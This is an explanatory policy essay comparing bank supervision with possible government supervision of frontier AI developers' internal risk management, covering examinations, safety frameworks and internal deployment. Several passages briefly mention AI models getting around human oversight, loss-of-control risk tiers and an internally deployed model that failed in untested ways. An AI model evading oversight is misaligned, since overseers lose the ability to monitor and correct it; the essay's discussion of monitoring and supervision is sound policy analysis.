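# Government supervisory access to AI developers' internal risk management

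## What it means to supervise a company from the inside

Bank supervision is the continuing oversight of banks by public officials who can demand unpublished information and have discretion over how to act on it. Several agencies do this work in the United States, including the Federal Reserve, the central bank, whose founding act of 1913 listed better supervision of banking among its purposes. Examiners, the officials who review banks, routinely read internal reports, question staff and test controls, and they do not need to suspect a breach of the law to do so.

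Supervisors can read the minutes of a bank board's risk committee. *Corporate governance* (2026), a set of guidelines from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where national bank supervisors agree on common standards, calls for boards to keep records of their deliberations, including dissenting opinions, and to give them to the supervisor when required.

Most governments cannot demand the equivalent from a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) says that governments cannot reliably determine which AI systems a developer runs internally, what those systems can do, or whether staff follow the company's announced safety procedures. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require some reporting, but Kwon and Casper found no independent means of verification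 in either. The US federal government continues to rely on self-regulation, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Whether governments should have rights over these companies similar to a bank examiner's depends first on what those rights are.

### Access and discretion

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills defines supervision by two elements. The first is the power to gather information. Supervisors review internal documents, observe meetings, interview employees at any level and ask for more data. The second is discretion over how to respond. Supervisors who object to what they find may give informal advice, require a change in practice, delay a product, begin formal enforcement or decide that the matter can wait.

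Access and discretion are of little use without each other. Officials who had only access could do no more than watch, or apply fixed penalties to a fixed list of breaches. If they had only discretion, they would have to base their decisions on whatever the company chose to tell them. The combination is powerful, and Wills concedes in his full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, that supervisors sometimes use this power with limited accountability.

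In *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (2017), Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York describe the work of supervision and distinguish it from regulation, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. They use "regulation" to mean writing the rules under which banks operate. Supervisors check compliance with those rules, but they also look for "unsafe or unsound" practices, and a practice can be unsound without breaking any particular rule.

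An example makes it easier to tell other forms of oversight apart. Suppose a developer has a safety framework, a written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a stated threshold. The framework commits the company to hold back any model that could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. A new model crosses that threshold in testing, and the head of safety writes a memo recommending a delay. Senior executives decide the test was badly designed and give the model to the whole research staff. They release nothing to the public, and so far nobody has come to harm.

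The case is hypothetical, though not far-fetched. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a nonprofit's comparison of developers' safety practices, the assessors urged OpenAI to remove its leadership's ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and to evaluate the risks of internal use before broad internal use begins. (This is a criticism of how OpenAI has arranged its decisions. It is no evidence that anyone has overridden the group.)

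A rule that made the framework binding would set the company's obligations but would not, by itself, show whether the company had met them.

A criminal or civil investigation could uncover nearly everything, since investigators can compel documents and testimony. But they need a reason to start one, usually an injury, a complaint or an employee who reports a problem, and here they don't have one yet. They also look for breaches, and there may be none if the framework leaves executives free to reject a test result.

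An external auditor, a private body that the company usually hires to check its claims or its compliance, might well see the memo, depending on the scope of the work. At a bank, the board's audit committee approves that scope and has a say in the auditor's appointment, pay and dismissal. It also matters who receives the auditor's report. Several leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, under which an independent auditor will assess each company's controls. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, a committee of the company's own board will evaluate the auditor's report.

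Public disclosure would show the framework and perhaps, months later, the test results for a model that the company had decided to sell. It would probably not show this model. Kwon and Casper point out that once a company releases a model, users, researchers, journalists and competitors all produce information about it, which they can't do for a model used only inside the company. Companies do sometimes volunteer bad news, but the executives in the hypothetical case do not publish it. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that preliminary evidence suggested a coming model might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

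Supervisors could ask for the test log, the memo and the minutes without waiting for anyone to get hurt. They could also ask the head of safety and the executives the same question separately. Eisenbach and colleagues describe New York Fed teams doing this with bankers, because inconsistent answers can point to a problem. One question they quote is "How did you get comfortable with that decision?"

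The question suits this case because the executives may have been right. Tests of AI models are imperfect, and a company that checks a test, finds it flawed and sets it aside has not been careless. An outsider, though, cannot tell that company from one that ignored the result because its research staff were impatient. Supervisors can tell them apart by reading the record of who saw the result and what reasons they gave. Supervisors could then accept the reasons, ask for a second test, or press the company to restrict access to the model until it has run one.

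Examiners could also miss the matter entirely. If the executives settled it in a corridor, there would be no minutes. Examiners might also have the memo and never read it, since large banks send their supervisors so much material that Eisenbach and colleagues count the volume as a difficulty. Either way, the public would usually learn nothing, because supervisors keep most of what they find confidential.

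### The three lines of defence in a bank

Examiners depend on a company to write down its own account of its risks, and large banks do so at length. Internal risk management consists of the people, procedures, tests and limits a company uses to find and control the dangers of its own activity. Banks typically organise it as "three lines of defence", which the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets out in its guidelines.

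A department that lends to property developers, for example, belongs to the first line, the business units. It earns money from the loans and is responsible for their risks, so its staff have to identify, assess and report those risks. The second line includes a risk management function that is independent of the lenders and measures risk across the whole bank. It can notice that several departments have each lent heavily to the same industry, which no single department would see. The second line also includes a compliance function, which watches for breaches of law and internal policy. Internal auditors, the third line, review whether the other two work, and the Committee's guidelines bar them from developing or running the functions they review.

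The board of directors oversees all of this. It approves the bank's risk appetite, which is the total amount and the kinds of risk the bank decides in advance that it is willing to take. The limits for each business follow from this appetite. The guidelines require systemically important banks, those whose troubles could spread through the financial system, to have a board risk committee with an independent chair and a majority of independent members. The chief risk officer reports to that committee on how much of the appetite the bank has used, breaches of limits, and plans to deal with them.

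The duplication is useful to an examiner. If the property lenders exceed their limit, the breach should appear in the department's own report, the risk function's measurements and the committee's minutes. If it is missing from any of them, something is wrong with the controls, even if the loans are repaid. Not every bank works this way. The Basel guidelines set out how a bank should work, and national authorities decide how to apply them.

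### The counterparts at a frontier developer

Frontier developers have some of the same risk management structures under other names. OpenAI has published enough about its own to serve as an example, though this is the company's description of itself.

The safety framework serves roughly the same purpose as a bank's risk appetite and limits. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The company sorts models into tiers for four kinds of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. A model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches the third if,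 for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

However, these tiers are descriptions, whereas a bank's limit is a number. OpenAI calls both its approach to manipulation and most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. The Future of Life Institute has pressed the company to make its thresholds measurable.

OpenAI uses capability tests to determine which tier a model is in. Before deployment, it runs evaluations whose scores serve as proxies for the real danger, and adds evidence such as attempts by human experts to elicit harmful behaviour from the model. It treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better tools or techniques may reveal more. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. The final decision is a matter of judgement, which is why the executives in the hypothetical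 case have room to argue.

Internal deployment has no close equivalent in a bank. Kwon and Casper define it as making an AI system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Unlike a system still in development, an internally deployed system is already doing work. Kwon and Casper give several reasons why this can be riskier than a public release. Companies often run internal versions without the usual safeguards, including "helpful-only" models designed to comply with any request. Employees may be able to change a system's instructions and connect it to other systems. An internal system may also do more consequential work, such as writing to the company's code or launching the training of other models, including its own successors.

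OpenAI's framework applies to models that the company has deployed externally and only "in some cases internally", where the concern is a model getting around human oversight. The company does monitor internal use. When it gave some staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks, the model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action and then restored limited access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists alignment testing and close monitoring as the safeguards for internal use, which follows a research stage where models are contained in closed environments.

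The main purpose of security is to protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. OpenAI describes protecting them with encryption, detailed logs and a requirement that more than one person approve access.

The company brings this evidence together when it decides whether to release a model. If the risk that remains after safeguards is higher than the company accepts, it does not deploy the model without further measures. If the risk is acceptable, the company writes down why and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification, drawing on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group. This document would be among the most valuable to an examiner. A more demanding version is the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases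 for frontier AI training* called safety cases an aspiration that the company was still working towards.

Board review comes last, and the signatories of the White House accord have promised a board committee for it.

Research and product teams correspond loosely to the first of the three lines, and safety staff to the second. A bank's risk function is independent of the business units, and its head reports to a committee made up mostly of independent directors. A safety group that company leaders can overrule is in a weaker position, at least if the board never hears when they do. The accord assumes that each company has internal auditors, the third line, since the board committee is to read their reports. An examiner would want to know early on how independent those auditors are of the safety staff.

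### Why supervisors examine the process

Federal Reserve examiners once relied heavily on checking transactions, and reviewed a large share of a bank's commercial loans one by one. The Federal Reserve's *Risk-focused Safety and Soundness Examinations and Inspections* (1996) explains that they moved away from this because banks had become able to change their risks too quickly for periodic checks to keep up. Examiners therefore put more of their effort into judging whether a bank can identify, measure, monitor and control its own risks. They still test some transactions to confirm that the controls work as the bank describes, and they test many more where the controls are weak or where they believe management has been less than candid.

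This also keeps the company responsible for its own risks. In the Federal Reserve's approach, as Eisenbach and colleagues describe it, the bank manages its risks and the supervisor makes sure its processes for doing so are strong. A supervisor who approved every loan would share responsibility for the bad ones. Weak processes are also a fault in their own right. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance for Assessing Risk Management at Supervised Institutions*, a bank's failure to set up management that adequately controls its risks counts as unsafe and unsound conduct.

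The obvious danger is that examiners end up grading paperwork. The Federal Reserve's current supervisory leadership thinks this has happened. In *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Guynn and Williams (2026) told examiners to put material financial risks first, to stop giving excessive attention to procedures and documents that pose no such risk, and in most cases to rely on internal audit's finding that a bank has fixed a problem. They could point to financial measures of serious harm, such as a loss that leaves a bank less than well capitalised. An examiner at a frontier developer would have no comparable measures, and so would find it harder to say which gaps in the process matter.

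The argument from speed also applies to AI, perhaps with more force. Kwon and Casper observe that developers can modify internal systems continuously, with no release date that would provide a natural time for inspection. But checking process alone has limits. OpenAI's tests missed the failures of its long-running model, and an examiner who had only confirmed that staff ran those tests would have found nothing wrong. Supervisors of AI developers would need to ask whether the tests measure the right things, and sometimes run their own.

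### Why governments supervise banks

Banks came under this regime because of the way they are funded and insured, not because they are unusually dishonest. A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lends the money out for years, so even a sound bank cannot repay everyone at once. If depositors fear that it will fail, each has reason to withdraw before the others, and the run can cause the failure they feared. Public deposit insurance removes most of that fear, but it also removes most depositors' reason to care how the bank behaves and moves the loss from a failure to the insurance fund. A government that backs the deposits therefore has an interest in seeing what the bank does with them.

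A bank's failure can also spread, because banks lend to one another and depositors who see one bank fail begin to doubt others. Eisenbach and colleagues find two aims in the Federal Reserve's policy for large institutions: to make a firm's failure less likely, and to reduce the damage to the financial system and the wider economy if it fails anyway. The second aim does not depend on deposit insurance, and in the United States supervision came first, since the Federal Reserve Act preceded federal deposit insurance by twenty years. Frontier developers hold no insured deposits and face no depositor runs, so the concern with damage to outsiders applies to them most directly.

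## How examiners inspect a bank's risk controls

Three federal agencies examine banks in the United States. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises state-chartered banks that have not joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that have joined, along with bank holding companies, the companies that own banks.

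### What the statutes allow

The oldest of these powers belongs to the OCC. Section 481 of title 12 of the U.S. Code, which descends from an act of 1864, allows an examiner to make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and to question its officers and agents under oath. The Comptroller, who heads the agency, decides how often to send examiners.

Examiners can also inspect the bank's affiliates, as far as needed to understand their dealings with the bank. If an affiliate refuses to cooperate, the OCC can fine the bank up to $5,000 a day, and the bank could forfeit its rights and franchises. A large bank would hardly notice the fine, and forfeiture is so drastic that few would expect the government to use it. Banks probably open their files because the same officials will be back next month and will have a say in whether the bank may expand.

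Section 1820 of the same title requires the responsible agency to conduct a full-scope, on-site examination of every insured bank at least once every 12 months. The agency may accept a state agency's examination in alternate periods. The interval is 18 months for smaller banks that are well capitalised and well managed, have good ratings, face no formal enforcement and have not recently come under new control. The U.S. Code set the size limit at $3 billion in assets. In September 2026 the agencies made more community banks eligible for the longer interval, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026).

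The Federal Reserve's authority over holding companies, in section 1844 of the U.S. Code, comes closest to a power to inspect risk management itself. The Federal Reserve can examine the risks inside a banking group that could threaten the group's banks or US financial stability, and the company's systems for monitoring and controlling those risks. It can issue subpoenas during an examination, and anyone who wilfully refuses to testify or produce records commits a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in prison. It must also rely as far as possible on other agencies' examination reports, so that a bank does not have to answer the same request twice.

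### One examination from plan to follow-up

Suppose a bank limits how much it lends to property developers. Its loan officers can override the limit in the loan system, and the bank makes the loan before anyone outside their department sees the override. All the borrowers have paid on time so far. The steps below for examining this hypothetical bank are largely those that Eisenbach and colleagues describe at the New York Fed.

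The team responsible for the bank starts the year with a risk assessment, listing the main dangers in the bank's business. It sees that property lending has grown quickly, so it adds an examination of lending limits to its supervision plan, which it does not show to the bank. For the largest firms, a committee of senior officials from across the Federal Reserve System sets the final priorities and reviews them twice a year, partly because there is usually more work than the staff can do.

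The examiners then send the bank a letter announcing the examination and requesting documents. These might include the limit policy, a file of every property loan above a certain size, a log of the past year's overrides, the risk committee's papers and the latest internal audit report. The examiners also write an internal "scope" memo setting out the questions they want to answer and the procedures they will follow.

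Supervisors do much of their reading off-site. They can request any report the bank produces, and they look most closely at those written for senior managers and the board, because these show what decision-makers knew. In this case the log contains 40 overrides, but only six appear in the committee's papers.

The examiners then interview staff. The head of property lending tells them that a risk officer clears each override by telephone. In a separate meeting, the risk officer says she receives a list at the end of the month. One of them may simply be mistaken, but the control does not work the way the bank's policy describes.

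Examiners test how badly a control fails by taking a sample of loans and tracing each one from application to approval. If staff approved 5 per cent of loans improperly, a random sample of 60 would contain at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). If they approved 1 per cent improperly, that figure would fall to about 45 per cent, so examiners need larger samples to detect rarer faults reliably. Examiners can improve their odds by choosing loans that look risky, such as the largest ones and those with overrides, but they then cannot estimate how common the fault is across the whole portfolio.

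At a closing meeting the examiners present their results orally. A written report follows, after other supervisors have reviewed the conclusions. None of this is quick. PwC's *Reimagining the bank examination process* (2025) puts the scoping stage alone at a couple of months, and the whole sequence at up to two years where it ends in an enforcement action. (PwC advises banks and was proposing a lighter process, so it had an interest in the slower cases.)

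The report might contain one supervisory finding, a "matter requiring attention", that gives the bank six months to stop overrides made without the risk function's prior approval. The bank writes a plan and the team reviews it. Before closing the finding, supervisors want evidence, from their own testing and from the bank's internal auditors, that the fix will last. They can be slow at this stage too. An inspector general found that Federal Reserve staff took "several months" to update their records after banks had resolved problems (Campbell, 2026, *Fed examiners were 'untimely' in closing supervisory findings*).

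Supervisors of large banks hold regular meetings with them and read their internal reports all year, and formal examinations take up only part of the supervisors' time. Eisenbach and colleagues count the equivalent of 189 New York Fed staff working on the largest firms in 2014. Of these, 25 worked on examinations of a single firm and 30 on work across several firms. Another 21 worked on closer but less formal inquiries, which teams often preferred because they could start and finish them sooner. The remaining 113 did routine monitoring and everything else.

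### From a finding to a public order

Supervisors could take stronger action if the bank in the example ignored the finding, or start with stronger action if the weakness were serious enough. The counts below, from Eisenbach and colleagues, are rounded to the nearest ten and cover the largest firms supervised by the New York Fed between January 2011 and November 2014.

| Action | How supervisors take it | Usually public? | Number |
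|---|---|---|---|
| Matter requiring attention | The Federal Reserve decides alone and sets a reasonable period for repair | No | 1,340 |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | The Federal Reserve decides alone, for urgent, serious or repeated problems | No | 160 |
| Memorandum of understanding, or "4(m)" agreement | The memorandum is an agreement with the firm, often with restrictions; a 4(m) agreement can follow when a group is poorly managed or short of capital | No | 20 |
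| Formal action, such as a written agreement, a cease and desist order or a fine | By agreement, or imposed on the firm | Yes | 20 |

About 97 per cent of the actions were in the first two rows. So in most supervision of this kind, officials privately tell a company to fix something, and the company does so, but slowly. The matters requiring attention that supervisors had closed by November 2014 had taken an average of 1.4 years to close. Roughly half of all the matters were still open, and the oldest had been open for almost four years.

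Formal actions have legal force. A firm that breaks one can face fines, limits on its growth or an order to sell assets. The private steps work partly because formal action can follow.

Weak controls at Wells Fargo allowed branch staff, who were under pressure to meet sales targets, to open accounts that customers had not asked for. OCC examiners questioned a senior executive in 2010 about hundreds of whistleblower complaints, but the agency's own review in 2017 found no record that the examiners had made the bank investigate the cause. The OCC issued formal findings on sales practices in 2015. In September 2016 the OCC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the city of Los Angeles imposed penalties of $185 million, less than 1 per cent of the bank's profit for that year.

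In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its total assets at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion, until the bank had improved its governance and risk controls. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025, more than seven years later. Unlike a fine, the cap cost the bank more the longer it took to fix the weaknesses. But the Federal Reserve imposed it eight years after examiners first raised questions, even though examiners had the relevant information from the start.

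### Ratings, and what a downgrade costs

Examiners also turn their judgement of an individual bank into a rating, using a system called CAMELS after its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They score each component, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The overall score is not an average, so a bank with plenty of capital can still receive a poor one if examiners think its managers do not understand its risks. The invented bank's overrides would count against it mainly under management.

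A bank whose score is downgraded can have to pay more for deposit insurance, face more frequent examinations if it is small, and have trouble merging or opening branches. Management usually learns of the downgrade well before any of this happens. According to Eisenbach and colleagues, supervisors also use ratings to tell a board how worried they are.

The Federal Reserve rates large holding companies separately. Since 2019 it has graded those with at least $100 billion in assets on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls, using a four-step scale from "broadly meets expectations" down to "deficient-2", with no overall score. Until November 2025, a company with a single "deficient-1" lost its "well managed" status and, with it, the freedom to make certain acquisitions. The Federal Reserve then changed the rule so that a company keeps this status with one such grade, even if the grade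 is for its risk controls.

### Dedicated teams and comparisons between banks

Examiners need to know a firm to make judgements like these. In 2014 the New York Fed assigned between 8 and 21 staff directly to each of the largest firms it supervised, 12 on average, and added about nine risk specialists per firm. The head of each team dealt with the chief executive and the board. Other members monitored the firm's finances, main businesses or corporate functions, and met the managers in charge of them.

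The teams had spent about 90 per cent of their hours in offices inside the banks over the previous decade, but by 2014 the share had fallen to about 55 per cent. Eisenbach and colleagues explain that remote access to the banks' systems had made the offices less necessary, and that moving out helped staff compare notes and stay independent. The Federal Reserve also requires team members to rotate within five years to protect their independence. Team leaders stayed for an average of only 2.3 years, so the teams must have lost some of their knowledge of the firm.

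Examiners who see only one bank cannot easily tell whether its practices are unusual. In a horizontal review, examiners put the same question to several banks at once and compare the answers. If five banks block a loan until the risk function has approved an override, and a sixth makes the loan first and gets approval afterwards, examiners can ask the sixth to explain why. The comparison can also reveal a weakness that all the banks share. PwC objects that examiners can use such reviews to turn one bank's practice into a standard for all banks, without the public consultation that a rule would require.

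In the annual stress test, supervisors go further and produce their own measurement. The Federal Reserve writes a hypothetical severe recession and uses its own models to project each large bank's losses and capital over nine quarters. In 2016 its capital review covered 33 firms, and it could object to a firm's capital plan and so restrict dividends and share repurchases. Since 2020 the projected losses have instead helped determine an extra layer of capital that each bank must hold. The test depends on decades of data about how loans perform in recessions, and even with that data, the quality of its results is limited by the quality of the scenario.

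### Model risk management

Banks rely on models to value securities, estimate how much they could lose and decide whom to lend to. Examining how banks use these models is the part of bank supervision closest to examining AI, because examiners have had to work out how to judge a company's use of a complicated tool that may have errors nobody has noticed.

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued their main guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, in April 2011. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had used models that underestimated how many investments would fall together in a severe downturn. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, says the models produced wrong results with high confidence and at scale, with too little independent challenge.

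Under SR 11-7, a bank was to keep an inventory of its models and give each one an owner. Staff independent of the developers were to validate each model by checking its theory and data, monitoring it in use and comparing its predictions with what happened. The central idea was "effective challenge", which meant that reviewers had to know enough to find faults and have enough standing in the bank to get them corrected. An examiner could ask to see the inventory, pick a model, read the validator's objections and find out what the developers had done about them. The New York Fed had the equivalent of 27 specialists in model risk in 2014.

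Much of this would carry over to a developer deciding whether a dangerous-capability test is sound. Comparing forecasts with outcomes would be harder, because a bank can check a credit model's forecasts against thousands of repayments and defaults every year, whereas a developer hopes the event that would prove its forecast wrong never happens.

SR 11-7 was formally non-binding guidance, but banks treated it as an obligation, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, concluded that it was a rule for the purposes of congressional review. The agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, which is explicitly softer. Failure to follow it will not in itself bring supervisory criticism. But a footnote quoted in Kelly's *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle* preserves the agencies' right to act on "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of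 model risk".

Kelly, a former regulator who now consults on model risk, thinks the change has removed box-ticking validations that protected banks from their supervisors' criticism more than from losses. She points out that validators must now work out when a model would perform satisfactorily, rather than just run a standard set of tests. The new guidance covers complex quantitative methods and defines model risk by its "adverse financial consequences". It also lets a bank with an urgent business need use a model before validation is complete.

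The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text, code or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The OCC says this is because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance covers a machine-learning system that estimates a borrower's chance of default, but generally not a language model that drafts the memo recommending the loan. The article in American Banker accepts that SR 11-7 fitted language models badly and had been slowing their adoption, but criticizes the agencies for removing the old framework without providing another for these models.

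By mid-2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in every routine examination, according to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026), which drew on a Reuters account. Examiners asked what limits banks had put on their systems' behaviour, who could step in during a failure, whether a system could be shut down, and whether it was using data it had no permission to use. So far they have treated this mainly as fact-finding, which is a reasonable way to learn about a new technology, but a bank that gives a poor answer may not know what a good answer would have been.

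### The narrowing of supervision in 2025 and 2026

The examination of the property lenders would go differently today because a new rule limits when examiners may make a formal finding. The OCC and the FDIC adopted the rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), on 27 August 2026, and it took effect on 2 November. It is the first regulation to define an unsafe or unsound practice, the legal ground for much bank enforcement. According to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), the practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also either have already done harm or be likely, if continued, to do material harm to the bank's financial condition or create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

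To issue a matter requiring attention, an examiner must now connect the criticism to objective facts and a material financial risk, and a gap in a policy or procedure is no longer enough, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor. The FDIC has also stopped using two other kinds of finding and is reviewing the outstanding ones to reclassify or close them. The rule also limits "lookbacks", or supervisory reviews of past activity, Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

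In June 2026 the agencies also deleted references to reputation risk, the danger that bad publicity harms a bank, from several joint documents (Federal Reserve, *Agencies remove additional references to reputation risk*, 2026). In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced that its supervision division in Washington would shrink by about 30 per cent, to roughly 350 people, by the end of 2026. Most examiners work for the regional Reserve Banks and were not part of that cut, but the Washington staff set policy for them and help decide serious cases.

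Supporters of the new approach have a case. According to the law firm Winthrop, banks had complained for years about inconsistent examinations, growing numbers of findings, and demands with no clear link to financial risk or a breach of law. A finding that a bank cannot easily contest works much like a rule, but it is not drafted in public as a rule is. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, expects the change to reduce overreach by examiners and the cost of complying with criticism that is formally non-binding. PwC adds that staff who spend their time documenting old informal practices for examiners are not looking for new dangers. When the OCC and FDIC (2026) announced the rule, they prioritized material financial risks, as the Federal Reserve's leadership had, and promised to tailor the standard to each institution's risks.

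The term "material" has no obvious boundary. Xiao (2026), in *Fed pivots to material risk*, warned in January that the risks that matter most could be hard to pinpoint. Campbell (2026), in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*, reports that banks, credit unions and supervisors made a similar complaint about a proposal to rebuild the CAMELS ratings around "material financial risk". If examiners and banks cannot agree on what the term covers, the new standard may cause as many disputes as the old one.

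Timing is a more serious difficulty. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who held Bowman's post before her, argued in November 2025 that supervisors need to be able to act before a weakness appears in a bank's results. In the invented bank, every borrower is still paying. An examiner who finds 34 overrides missing from the risk committee's papers can show that a control is broken but has little evidence that losses are coming, and would have to argue from what might happen if property prices fell. Some examiners would make that argument successfully, but others would settle for an informal remark and let the bank decide whether to fix the control, which is what the rule's supporters intend for smaller risks.

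The two changes also compound each other for banks' models. A bank no longer faces criticism merely for departing from the model guidance, and the remaining ground for action, an unsafe or unsound practice, is now narrower at the OCC and the FDIC. The new definition of such a practice measures harm by losses to the bank and the insurance fund. A legislature that borrowed it for AI developers would need to replace that measure, because most victims of a dangerous model would be outside the company.

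### Practice in the UK and the euro area

European supervisors have similar access but rely less on a long list of findings. In the euro area, the European Central Bank supervises the largest banks through joint teams of its own staff and national officials. Separate teams carry out on-site inspections, so people who don't meet a bank's managers every week also examine it. Each year the supervisors score the bank from 1 to 4 on its business model, governance, and risks to capital and liquidity, and set a capital requirement specific to that bank. A bank with weak risk controls may therefore have to hold more capital even if it has lost no money.

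In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, also sets requirements for individual banks. Its supervisors review each large bank annually and write to the board about the main risks and the action they expect. They can commission an outside expert to investigate a particular control. UK law makes named senior managers personally accountable for their areas of the business, so in the property-lending case, a British supervisor would know from the start which executive was accountable for the overrides.

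## Whether inspecting banks makes them safer

Whether supervision makes banks safer is hard to establish, because supervisors spend the most time on the banks that worry them. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) reports that from 2006 to 2014, holding companies with one of the three worst ratings received two to three times as many hours of Federal Reserve supervision as highly rated ones. A simple comparison of the two groups would show more bad loans and less stable earnings at the heavily supervised banks, which could make supervision look harmful.

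Economists have therefore looked for cases in which the amount of supervision changed for reasons unrelated to the banks' condition, but they have found only a few.

### A district that lost its supervisors

The clearest case comes from the early 1980s, when twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and lent mostly for house purchases. The Little Rock, Arkansas, bank covered five states. In September 1983 it moved to Dallas, mainly because Dallas was easier to reach, and offered its employees little help to relocate. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned. Most of the others were clerical staff or junior assistants, which left two field supervisors to watch almost 500 institutions across 550,000 square miles. Supervision did not return to normal for about two years.

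Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, compared the district's federally chartered institutions, about 170 of them, with those in the rest of the country. All of them operated under the same federal rules. The method takes the change in the district and subtracts the change elsewhere, so that national trends drop out:

effect = (after − before, in the district) − (after − before, elsewhere)

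Kandrac and Schlusche found that commercial property loans, construction loans and similar investments rose as a share of assets by about 3.5 percentage points more in the district than elsewhere on average, and by more than 7 points more by the end of 1985. These investments were riskier than home loans, and Congress had only recently opened them up to these institutions. The shift was large for an industry whose capital averaged about 3.5 per cent of assets. The district's institutions also grew 15 to 21 per cent more than the others. Their reported capital ratios improved slightly, but only because they made more use of generous accounting items. Without those items, the ratio fell by about one percentage point.

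The result barely changed when Kandrac and Schlusche left out Texas, where an oil and property boom in these years could have produced the same pattern. It also held when they compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, neither of which produced much oil. Commercial banks in the same district, matched for size and type of business but with a different supervisor, showed no such change. The extra risk-taking also stopped in 1986, when the other districts sent 250 staff to examine institutions for six weeks, even though these staff knew nothing about the individual institutions beforehand.

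Kandrac and Schlusche estimate the damage at roughly 24 additional failures and $5.4 billion in losses to the deposit insurance fund. They call this a naive calculation because it assumes that risk and failure were related in the same way in this district as in others. They also found that failures in the district cost the fund more than comparable failures elsewhere, by about 30 per cent of the failed institution's assets. One reason was that insolvent institutions stayed open longer.

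This is good evidence that removing almost all supervision is dangerous, at least just after a deregulation. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of adding a tenth examiner to a team of nine. The work was also divided in an unusual way. Examiners checked the books but could not demand corrections, while a separate group, the supervisors, judged the quality of loans and pressed boards to act. Examinations fell by 28 per cent, and many shrank to part-day visits, but the mass resignation was in the supervisors' division. The district therefore lost some of its access and nearly all of its discretion, and the study cannot separate the effects of the two losses.

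### What extra attention does

Hirtle and her colleagues studied a smaller and more ordinary difference, between banks that rank high by size in their Federal Reserve district and similar banks that rank lower in theirs. The boundaries of the twelve districts have hardly changed since 1913, although the banks inside them have. In 2014 the largest holding company in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, and the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion, so a company with $20 billion would rank near the top in St Louis and much lower in New York. The researchers expected senior supervisors to concentrate on the largest companies in their own district, and the time records supported this. Companies ranked roughly in the top five of their district received at least twice as many supervisory hours as their size, complexity, performance and ratings would predict.

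They then matched each of these companies with two similar ones that ranked lower in other districts, and compared them from 1991 to 2014. At the higher-ranked companies, the share of loans in serious arrears was about a quarter lower and earnings were about 40 per cent less volatile. Hirtle and colleagues separately estimated that 20 per cent more supervisory hours went with a 9 to 10 per cent fall in earnings volatility, which protects a bank about as much as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital. Profits were no lower, and growth was not significantly slower.

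The result on volatility is stronger than the one on bad loans, which is barely statistically significant and weakens after controlling for differences between districts. Most of the benefit appeared in downturns. The two groups differed much less in good years, so a researcher with data only from a calm decade could easily have concluded that the extra hours achieved little.

The study also doesn't show what the supervisors did with those hours. The closely watched companies did not receive significantly more supervisory findings, and they were no more likely to mention a chief risk officer or a risk committee in their filings to shareholders. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that supervision strengthens the position of risk managers in arguments inside the bank. This explanation is consistent with the results, but nobody observed those arguments.

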